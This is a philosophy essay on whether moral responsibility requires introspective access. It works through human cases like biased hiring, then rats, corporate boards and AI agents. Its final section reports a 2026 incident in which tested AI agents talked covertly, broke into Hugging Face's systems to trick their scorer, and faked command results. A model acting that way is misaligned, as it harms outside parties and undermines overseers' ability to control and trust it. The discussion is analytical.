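George Sher thinks forgetting can be blameworthy even if it doesn't show a lack of care. In *Who Knew?* (2009), he describes a woman who leaves her dog in a van on a hot day while she collects her children from school. A dispute keeps her there for hours, and she forgets about the dog, which collapses from the heat. Sher rejects what he calls the searchlight view, that people are responsible only for what they are aware of doing. He holds the woman responsible because she should have realised the dog was in danger, and because her failure to do so comes from the same psychology that normally enables her to respond to reasons.

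This separates Sher from Smith, who looks for a judgement that the forgetting reflects. In *Who's in Charge Here?* (2008), an earlier reply to Levy, Sher distinguishes his position from attributionism, the family of views that includes Smith's. He also defends the idea that acts we don't consciously choose can still be within our control, though he concedes that the phrasing is awkward.

Almost everything a person forgets has some explanation in her psychology, so Sher relies heavily on the claim that she *should* have remembered. Defenders of an awareness requirement can ask how she was supposed to remember if nothing brought the dog to mind.

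They may also trace her responsibility back to an earlier choice. She knew she was leaving the dog in the van, and she could have taken it with her. This strategy works well for someone who drinks before driving, because he knows the danger when he starts drinking. King and Carruthers raise two problems for it in other cases. The earlier choice may itself involve forgetting, as when someone misses a birthday because she forgot to put it in her calendar. The earlier choice may also be much less serious than what follows, as leaving a dog in a van for five minutes is a small fault compared with leaving it there for hours.

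A defender of tracing could accept that the woman deserves only as much blame as the small fault warrants, and that the rest was bad luck. Many people would find that too lenient, but it isn't absurd, since we might well judge another parent who took the same risk but got back in five minutes just as careless.

### If decisions are never conscious

Carruthers's view that all decisions are unconscious would be a problem for anyone who thinks responsibility requires a conscious decision. According to Peters's *Conscious Propositional Attitudes and Moral Responsibility* (2014), King and Carruthers argued in 2012 that there are no conscious decisions and that this undermines moral responsibility.

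The argument can support opposite conclusions. If responsibility requires a conscious decision and nobody has ever made one, then nobody has ever been responsible for anything. But someone who is sure that people are sometimes responsible can infer that responsibility doesn't require a conscious decision. King and Carruthers reject such a requirement in their 2022 paper, though they rely mainly on the cases of forgetting and bias.

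In *A role for consciousness after all* (2012), Levy replied to the 2012 argument by claiming that becoming aware of the *content* of an attitude changes how we behave, however we become aware of it. Suppose Nora has decided to resign, but learns this only when she hears herself think "I'll resign". She can now consider what resigning would do to her colleagues and change her mind, even if she inferred her decision from her inner speech.

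This is a good reply, and it shows how little introspection Levy's thesis requires. It also shows that the thesis is weaker than the requirement King and Carruthers attack in 2022, that the main psychological causes of an act, including the beliefs and perceptions that guide it, must be conscious. Levy rejects that requirement too, since he doesn't think the poisoner needs to be conscious of everything that led him to use poison.

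King and Carruthers argue that sleepwalkers aren't responsible because most of the brain regions that evaluate options and make decisions are inactive during sleepwalking, so what a sleepwalker does reflects nothing about his values. That would excuse Parks even if awareness didn't matter. To decide between this explanation and Levy's, we need someone who is unaware of what makes her action wrong but whose values and decision-making are working normally. The manager is such a person, and the two sides disagree about whether she is responsible.

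### Rude words and hungry judges

Caruso (2015), in *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility, then People are Less Responsible*, accepts Levy's thesis but thinks it excuses more people than Levy realises. They agree about sleepwalkers and unconscious bias but disagree about people whose circumstances influence them without their knowledge.

In one experiment, seminary students came across a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of those who had been told to hurry, 10% stopped to help, compared with 63% of those who had plenty of time. Levy thinks the students who hurried past can still be responsible. They may not have known how much the hurry affected them, but they knew they were walking past a man who seemed to need help.

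Caruso gives three examples in which he thinks people don't understand the moral significance of what they are doing:

| Influence | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Unscrambling sentences with words about rudeness | 67% interrupted a conversation, compared with 38% after neutral words and 16% after polite ones |
| A briefcase on the table during a game for money | People played more selfishly than they did near a backpack |
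| A parole judge's time since the last break | Favourable rulings fell from 65% to almost none |

He argues that these people consciously assess only a made-up reason for what they do, as the participants in the police-chief experiment did.

The argument works better for the judges than for the people who interrupted. Someone who cuts into a conversation can see that she is interrupting, and that makes it rude whether or not she knows about the list of words. But if a judge refuses parole because he is tired, the refusal is wrong because of the reason for it, and he doesn't know that reason, so he is in the same position as the manager.

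The evidence behind these examples is also weaker than Caruso suggests, and not only because priming experiments like the one about rudeness have been hard to repeat. Critics of the parole study pointed out that the order of the cases wasn't random, and that prisoners without lawyers, who rarely get parole, tended to come last before a break. Caruso himself leaves open how often people's circumstances influence them in this way. (Like Levy, he also thinks that nobody ever deserves blame, for reasons that have nothing to do with consciousness.)

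### Wanting a desire to move one

Harry Frankfurt's account of free will seems to require people to look inward. In *Freedom of the will and the concept of a person* (1971), he observed that people have desires about their own desires. If someone wants a certain desire to be the one that moves her to act, she has what he called a second-order volition. (Unlike the volitions discussed so far, it doesn't start an action. It is a wish about what should.)

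Frankfurt compared three drug addicts. The unwilling addict takes the drug but wants to act on his desire to stay clean instead. The willing addict is happy to act on his craving. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The unwilling addict can say that his craving moved him against his will, but the willing addict can't, even if his craving is just as strong.

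Suppose a manager prefers to hire young people but doesn't know it, and so has no opinion about that preference. She still isn't a wanton, Harry Frankfurt's term for someone who doesn't care which of her desires move her to act, because she wants her wish for experienced staff to determine whom she hires. Her preference for youth conflicts with that, just as a tenant's cat breaks a landlord's rule against pets even if the landlord hasn't noticed it. So a desire can conflict with what someone wants to be moved by even if she has never discovered that desire through introspection.

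Endorsing a desire seems to require more, because the manager must represent the desire in some way, but she need not introspect it. She could learn of her preference from her hiring record and decide that she is happy with it. Frankfurt also allowed that people can want something without being aware of it, or while believing that they don't want it. If this is also true of second-order desires, she could even endorse her preference unconsciously.

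In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson objected that second-order desires are just more desires. If we need to ask whether someone wants to be moved by her wish for a cigarette, we can also ask whether she wants to be moved by her wish not to smoke, and so on. Frankfurt thought that a person could end this series of questions by identifying decisively with one of her desires, but Watson found this arbitrary. He suggested that a person's own standpoint consists of what she *values*, meaning what she judges worth doing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent with his racket without thinking it at all worth doing. He can judge this by thinking about hitting people, without having to compare his desires.

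Watson's account therefore makes introspection even less important, but it gives an odd result for the manager. Hiring Ben fits her values because she sincerely judges that he is the best person for the job, even though her bias produced that judgement. Favouring the young doesn't fit her values, but she has never asked herself whether it is worth doing.

Huck is a difficult case for both Frankfurt and Watson. He thinks he ought to turn Jim in, and he may well want to follow his conscience. His sympathy for Jim then looks like the unwilling addict's craving, yet Arpaly praises him for it. Frankfurt and Watson could say that Huck does a good thing without being fully in charge of it. But Arpaly's description seems closer to the truth, because we learn more about Huck from his sympathy than from the opinions he grew up with.

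### Causal stories about oneself

Liu and Lau's proposal combines a higher-order view of consciousness with the capacity to tell causal stories about oneself. One example of such a story is the false claim "I hired Ben because he was experienced."

If responsibility requires only the capacity to tell these stories, the manager easily meets the requirement, but if it requires a true story about the act in question, she doesn't, and neither do many of the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. The capacity is the more plausible requirement for being responsible in general, but it can't fully explain when people are responsible. Someone who puts arsenic in a friend's tea, reasonably mistaking it for sugar, can tell causal stories about herself as well as anyone, and we would still excuse her.

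### The manager before and after she sees her record

Suppose a colleague shows the manager her last two hundred decisions, and she accepts that youth has been deciding them. The accounts give these verdicts on whether she is responsible for favouring the young:

| Account | Before she sees the record | Afterwards, if she knowingly carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Levy | No | She meets the awareness requirement |
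| Arpaly | Yes, if her choices show too little concern for older applicants | Yes, and the lack of concern is clearer |
| Smith | Yes, if the preference reflects her judgement of older people | Yes |
| Sher | Yes, if she should have noticed and her own psychology explains why she didn't | Yes |
| King and Carruthers | Yes | Yes, and usually more so |
| Frankfurt | The preference conflicts with what she wants to be moved by | Yes, if she now wants it to move her |
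| Watson | Unclear, because she values hiring Ben but not favouring the young | Yes, if she judges it worth doing |

Caruso agrees with Levy in both columns. Both would add that even in the second column she doesn't strictly *deserve* blame, because nobody does.

Most of the disagreement is about the first column, where Levy's verdict depends on the manager's history. If the personnel department once asked managers to check their decisions for age bias, and she deleted the email because she didn't want to know, she was aware of a reason to look. Levy could then hold her responsible for not looking. If nobody ever raised the possibility, he can't hold her responsible, even though the records were in her filing cabinet.

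Sinnott-Armstrong, Maoz and Mudrik, in *Are you responsible for your unconscious self?*, would rather hold people like her responsible and train them to recognise how unconscious influences affect their decisions. Their example is a doctor who prescribes less medicine to Black patients than to white ones. His patients would clearly benefit if he learned to spot this, but we could train him and change his procedures without deciding that he deserved blame for the prescriptions he has already written. Levy can support the training, which would make the doctor aware of the facts that Levy's thesis requires him to be aware of.

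Once the manager has seen the record, her colleagues can ask her why she favours young applicants. She can then give reasons or change her mind, as Dennett thought responsible people must be able to do. She has still never noticed herself preferring a young applicant, and may not be able to. She has only an accurate belief about her reasons, which she got from the record, but none of the accounts in the table requires more self-knowledge than that.

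She may also try to stop and fail. Suppose she covers up dates of birth on applications, but the graduation dates still influence her. She knows she is prone to this, but not that it is happening with the current applicant. Levy would have to ask whether the danger comes to mind easily as she reads, and whether it affects what she does. A month after seeing the record, it probably does. Two years later, when she is sure she has cured herself, it may not, and his thesis could then excuse her again. King and Carruthers would be less forgiving, and would ask why such a serious warning no longer seemed important enough to hold her attention.

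## Agency and responsibility in animals, companies and AI systems

The manager who favours the young has introspective access to some of her other goals, so we can't conclude from her case that a being without any such access could act on goals. Rats, companies and AI systems are better test cases.

### Rats and spoiled food

In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. After the rats had eaten one of the two foods, the researchers injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Some rats came to dislike the food they had worked for, and others the free food. When the rats got the lever back, those that disliked the food they had worked for pressed it less than the others did.

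No food arrived during this test, so the rats couldn't learn from it that pressing now led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned at different times: that pressing produced this food and that this food was bad. Nausea in general can't explain the result, because both groups had been sick.

Adams found the following year that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses were sensitive to the change, whereas rats trained with 500 kept pressing. Pressing seems to have begun as a goal-directed action and become a habit. This may not hold for people, since Sanne de Wit and her colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce such habits through extra training in 2018.

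A rat can pass the devaluation test without thinking about its own desires. It needs to expect food from the lever and to value the food less than before, and both are first-order states. A later experiment by Bernard Balleine and Dickinson suggests that a rat can be unaware of a change in what it likes. They made rats ill once, after a session of pressing. The rats later pressed as much as ever, unless they had tasted the food again in the meantime. Dickinson has told a similar story about himself. He ate watermelon, was sick after drinking too much wine, and went looking for more watermelon the next day. When he put it in his mouth, he discovered that he no longer liked it.

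Balleine and Dickinson think a new aversion comes to affect planning through the feeling of disgust. If they are right, phenomenal consciousness plays a role in the pursuit of goals. But Dickinson discovered his own new aversion to watermelon when he tasted it, without needing to examine his own mind.

Rats may have a little self-knowledge of another kind. In 2007 Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal had rats judge whether a noise was short or long, and let them decline the test for a smaller, guaranteed reward. The rats declined more often when the noise was hard to classify. Critics replied that the rats could have learned to decline after noises of medium length without registering any uncertainty. If the critics are wrong, rats are a less clear counterexample to the claim that agents must be capable of *some* access. They would still be good evidence that an agent doesn't need access to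 the goal of each action, since judging its chances on a test is different from knowing why it pressed a lever.

A rat can act on goals without being morally responsible for what it does. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) gives the example of a bear that takes food from campers. The bear acts purposefully but doesn't deserve blame for stealing, because moral requirements don't apply to it. Introspection wouldn't change that, since a bear that knew how much it wanted the food still wouldn't understand that the food belonged to someone.

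### Three directors and a heater

A company is a different kind of candidate for agency because it can draw on many moral concepts but has no brain. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on both. They have to explain how a group could have a view of its own, since that view can't simply be whatever most of its members believe.

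Suppose three directors must decide whether their company should recall a heater. They agree that the company should recall the heater if and only if it is a fire risk and a recall would remove that risk.

| Director | Is the heater a fire risk? | Would a recall remove the risk? | Should the company recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bruno | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
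| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The board can vote on the premises and draw the conclusion, which means recalling the heater although two of the three directors oppose it, or it can vote only on the conclusion and leave the heater on sale.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can accept every combination of consistent opinions, give each member equal weight, treat every question in the same way and always produce complete and consistent group judgements. To be consistent, a group must therefore sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat the group as an agent in its own right, although they accept that its attitudes depend entirely on what its members think and do.

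The company can pass the same tests as other agents, though a sceptic may say that it is only three people following a rule. If customers ignore its letters about the heater, it can advertise the recall on television, and if a laboratory shows that the heater was safe, it can end the recall. To predict these actions, we need to know what the company has decided, and Bruno's and Clara's opinions about the recall would mislead us.

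The voting rule also affects what the company can truthfully say about itself. If the directors vote on the premises, the company can say that it recalled the heater because the heater was dangerous and a recall would help, even though only Amina believes both. If they vote on the conclusion, the company decides against a recall but has no reason to report. It can't truthfully say that the heater is safe, because two directors think it isn't, or that a recall wouldn't help, because two directors think it would. The company would have to make up a reason even if every director were honest about her own vote.

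Even with the better rule, the company's self-knowledge is not much like introspection, because its officers get it by reading the minutes, which an outsider with a court order could also read. The minutes are better than the manager's hiring record in one way, since a board partly settles its grounds by passing a resolution that states them, much as Anscombe thought an agent's own description helps make her action what it is. But the official grounds can still differ from what moved the directors to vote. If all three were really thinking about a rival's lawsuit, the minutes will be as mistaken as the manager is.

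List and Pettit say that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and get evidence about its options, and can control which one it takes. They don't require introspective access. Their case for including groups rests partly on disasters such as that of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. But the company's prosecution for manslaughter collapsed, because English law at the time required someone senior to be personally guilty. If only individuals can be responsible, a badly run company can cause deaths for which nobody fully answers. Managers can still be held responsible when the company is.

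The example of companies doesn't prove that agency is possible without consciousness, however. As Semler points out, companies contain conscious people, and someone could argue that those people supply whatever agency the company has.

### Programs that learn from reward

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement, which means they try actions and become more likely to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2023 that even simple systems of this kind meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, because they interact with an environment and learn from the results to choose outputs that serve a goal. Some of these systems also use a model of their environment to predict the results of various actions before taking one, and he thinks this could reasonably count as acting for reasons.

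The devaluation test shows the difference. In a hypothetical version, two programs have learned to press a lever for food worth 10 points, while doing nothing is worth 0. Their programmers then give them spoiled food without the lever, so both can learn that the food is now worth -5.

The first program stores only a value for pressing, which is still 10, and after each press moves it a fifth of the way towards the value of the result. If pressing now delivers the spoiled food, worth -5, the stored value falls to 7 after one press, then to 4.6, 2.7 and 1.1. The program stops after the fifth press, when the value drops just below 0. The second program stores the facts that pressing produces food and that the food is now worth -5. It calculates that pressing would be worth -5 and does not press again. Adams's rats resembled the second program after 100 rewarded presses and the first after 500.

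The second program needs no more introspection than the first. It assigns the food a value of -5 but does not represent itself as disliking spoiled food.

Formosa and colleagues grant basic agency to bacteria but deny it to current AI systems. They argue that these systems can pursue only objectives their programmers fixed in advance, whereas a bacterium continually adjusts itself to survive. This objection concerns where a goal comes from and how flexibly the system pursues it, so it would apply equally to a program that could describe its own workings perfectly. The objection is also weaker than it seems, because animals have goals they didn't choose, such as a rat's liking for sugar.

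### Moral agency without feeling

Semler argues that a robot without phenomenal consciousness could be a *moral* agent, meaning one that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. She makes the case by examining four capacities that moral agents need.

The first is action, which depends on beliefs, desires and intentions that needn't feel like anything. The second is having moral concepts. A robot that had never felt pain could know that people try to avoid pain, that pain changes how they behave and that causing it is bad. We already rely on knowledge like this when we think about other people's pain. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can fully grasp "morally wrong" without moral emotions, just as a blind woman with a device for detecting colours couldn't grasp everything about red. Semler replies that the blind woman has the concept of red even if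 she misses some of its connections.

The third capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would injure nobody. He has to notice the injury, count it against the quick route and be able to choose accordingly. He may feel a pang, but Semler sees no step that requires one. The fourth is moral understanding, which includes being able to follow an explanation of why something is wrong, put it in one's own words and apply it to a new case. Experience often deepens it. Cillian learns something about disloyalty when a friend betrays him, but he already understood enough to avoid being disloyal himself.

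A critic can point out that Cillian has had many other feelings to draw on. Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness, so her claim that such a being is possible is partly speculative. She also accepts that people who base responsibility on emotions may reject her conclusion. Her more modest claim is that anyone who requires consciousness must now explain what it adds.

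She rejects only a requirement of *phenomenal* consciousness. She regards access consciousness as clearly necessary, since Aleks can't weigh an injury if information about it never reaches his reasoning. As in Levy's account, the information he needs is about the world, not about how he decides.

Semler's most persuasive example is a being that behaves exactly like a human but feels nothing. It harms someone, explains why it did so and why that was wrong, and offers compensation. Because it knows its own reasons, it is easier to accept as responsible. If its explanation were sincere but false, it would still have all four capacities and would be in the manager's position. Her argument therefore gives no reason to require introspection, but her example doesn't test whether we would accept a being without it as responsible.

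### Owning an act and answering for it

The opposing case is that a language model can discuss right and wrong without ever being committed to anything it says. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues as follows:

1. Only an agent that can bear commitments is morally responsible.
2. To bear commitments, an agent must have states that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to attribute its actions to itself.
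3. Language models can do neither.
4. So language models are not morally responsible.

Keshet illustrates the second premise with a thermometer. A thermometer that reads 22°C in a freezing room is broken, but it hasn't made a mistake, because the reading never meant anything to it. By contrast, a woman who makes a promise understands that she has bound herself, and can recognise later that she has failed to keep it. Language models pick their words by sampling, which is partly random, but Keshet argues that this randomness doesn't make any of their answers their own.

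That last point is right, but it doesn't settle whether the model has chosen anything, because a user can remove the randomness by telling the program always to take the most probable word. Keshet also says that sampling plays no part in training. This is out of date for many of the models that now work as agents, because their developers let them produce answers or carry out tasks and then reinforce the successful attempts. Such training may not give a model's states any meaning of their own, but an argument based on how models learn has to take it into account.

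An agent could meet both of Keshet's requirements without introspective access to its decisions. A rat's expectation of sugar could mean something to the rat even if the rat never thinks about that expectation. Self-attribution comes closer to requiring access, and resembles the first-person representation that Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller require. But the agent only has to attribute the act to itself, so the manager can say "I hired Ben", defend it and take it back while being wrong about why she hired him.

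Commitment doesn't require accurate self-knowledge, either. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) starts from the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami's view that a person committed to a norm must be ready to accept criticism for breaking it and to try to do better. On Fleig-Goldstein's account, someone who breaks a norm she is committed to is, at first sight, blameworthy, while a system that breaks a norm it isn't committed to is merely incompetent. The manager is committed to hiring for experience but breaks that commitment without knowing it. If she would accept the criticism and try to change, we can hold her to account.

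Fleig-Goldstein proposes to test for commitment by checking whether a system keeps doing as well as its limits allow when those limits change. This avoids having to find beliefs inside a machine, which he thinks will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. A tired driver, for example, might leave a longer gap to the car in front without noticing that she is tired, so the test measures how she copes with her limits, not whether she can report them. It is less clear whether coping well is enough for a commitment. A burglar who works more slowly when he is tired adapts just as skilfully, but this doesn't show that he thinks he *ought* to burgle.

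Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, describes a kind of answerability that involves forming commitments, keeping them over time, detecting conflicts between them and revising them after mistakes. He is writing about commitments to how things are, but the same structure would matter for promises. Suppose a chatbot promises to stop flattering a user but has no trace of the promise the next day. It hasn't kept its commitment over time, even if it could have accurately explained why it flattered the user.

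Formosa and colleagues come closest to requiring introspection. They say a fully autonomous agent must be aware of itself as a distinct agent and be able to examine and revise its values. They also require that its values be its own, and compare current AI systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing. Examining and revising one's values takes some accurate self-knowledge, but that knowledge needn't come from introspection, since the manager could get hers from the hiring record.

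Formosa and colleagues also don't require this of every agent. In their example, a bacterium acts without it, and they leave open whether a future system without consciousness could be a moral agent in a limited sense. Such a system would have to identify moral considerations in a wide range of new situations and weigh them against one another. A toaster that switched on a warning light because it had deliberated about the duty to prevent burns would be too limited to qualify.

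### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited investigators from METR, a research nonprofit, to find out what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

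The investigators inferred the agents' motive from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote as they worked, and from more than 70,000 messages and files. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, says the motive that appeared most often in the written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer for their tests worked so that they could trick it. Some agents were looking for solutions to their own tasks or for shared resources.

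Their situation supports this reading. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so a stolen solution would have been of little use to them. They had also worked out how to produce the codes that were supposed to prove success, but they wrongly thought the scorer would check how they had obtained them. The agents lacked information about the scorer. They tried several ways of getting around the imagined check before and during the attack, and this kind of flexibility distinguishes acting on a goal from following a routine. Nobody tested this with a kind of devaluation experiment, telling the agents that the scorer made no such check to see whether they would lose interest in Hugging Face.

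The written reasoning is better evidence than a later explanation, because the agents produced it while they were deciding. It could still leave out what actually influenced them, as Claude's account of its addition did. For example, if training had given them a general tendency to satisfy scorers, they might never have mentioned it. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and the investigators couldn't question the main model involved.

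The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught one. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had faked the results of commands. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they could have missed subtler ones. The match between the agents' reasoning and their actions therefore matters more than any single line of either.

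According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the others. If that reasoning guided them, they had the sort of information that Levy requires for responsibility and that the manager lacks. That isn't enough to make them responsible. Semler also requires that the recognition could have changed what they did, and Keshet would deny that their words expressed any commitment. The group as a whole is harder to classify. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest, and the agents had conventions for assigning and vetoing work, but their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. List and Pettit would want more evidence that the group kept its judgements consistent.

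Süddeutsche Zeitung's *OpenAI übernimmt Verantwortung für KI-Hackerangriff* reported that OpenAI had taken responsibility for the hack and promised stronger safeguards. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported that instead of a lawsuit, Hugging Face's chief executive wanted $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the models had done. By November, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the incident.

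Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that an investigation that concentrates on the models' behaviour and neglects what OpenAI's managers decided could build the company's defence for it. The danger is real, but it comes from confusing whether an agent had a goal with who must answer for what it did. A dog that bites a postman may well have a goal, and its owner still has to explain why the gate was open. OpenAI likewise has to explain how it designed and supervised its tests, whatever its agents were trying to achieve. A large share of the agents' runs had ended by early on 12 July, and none of those agents could pay Hugging Face or change how the next test was run. OpenAI, which had the transcripts, could do both.
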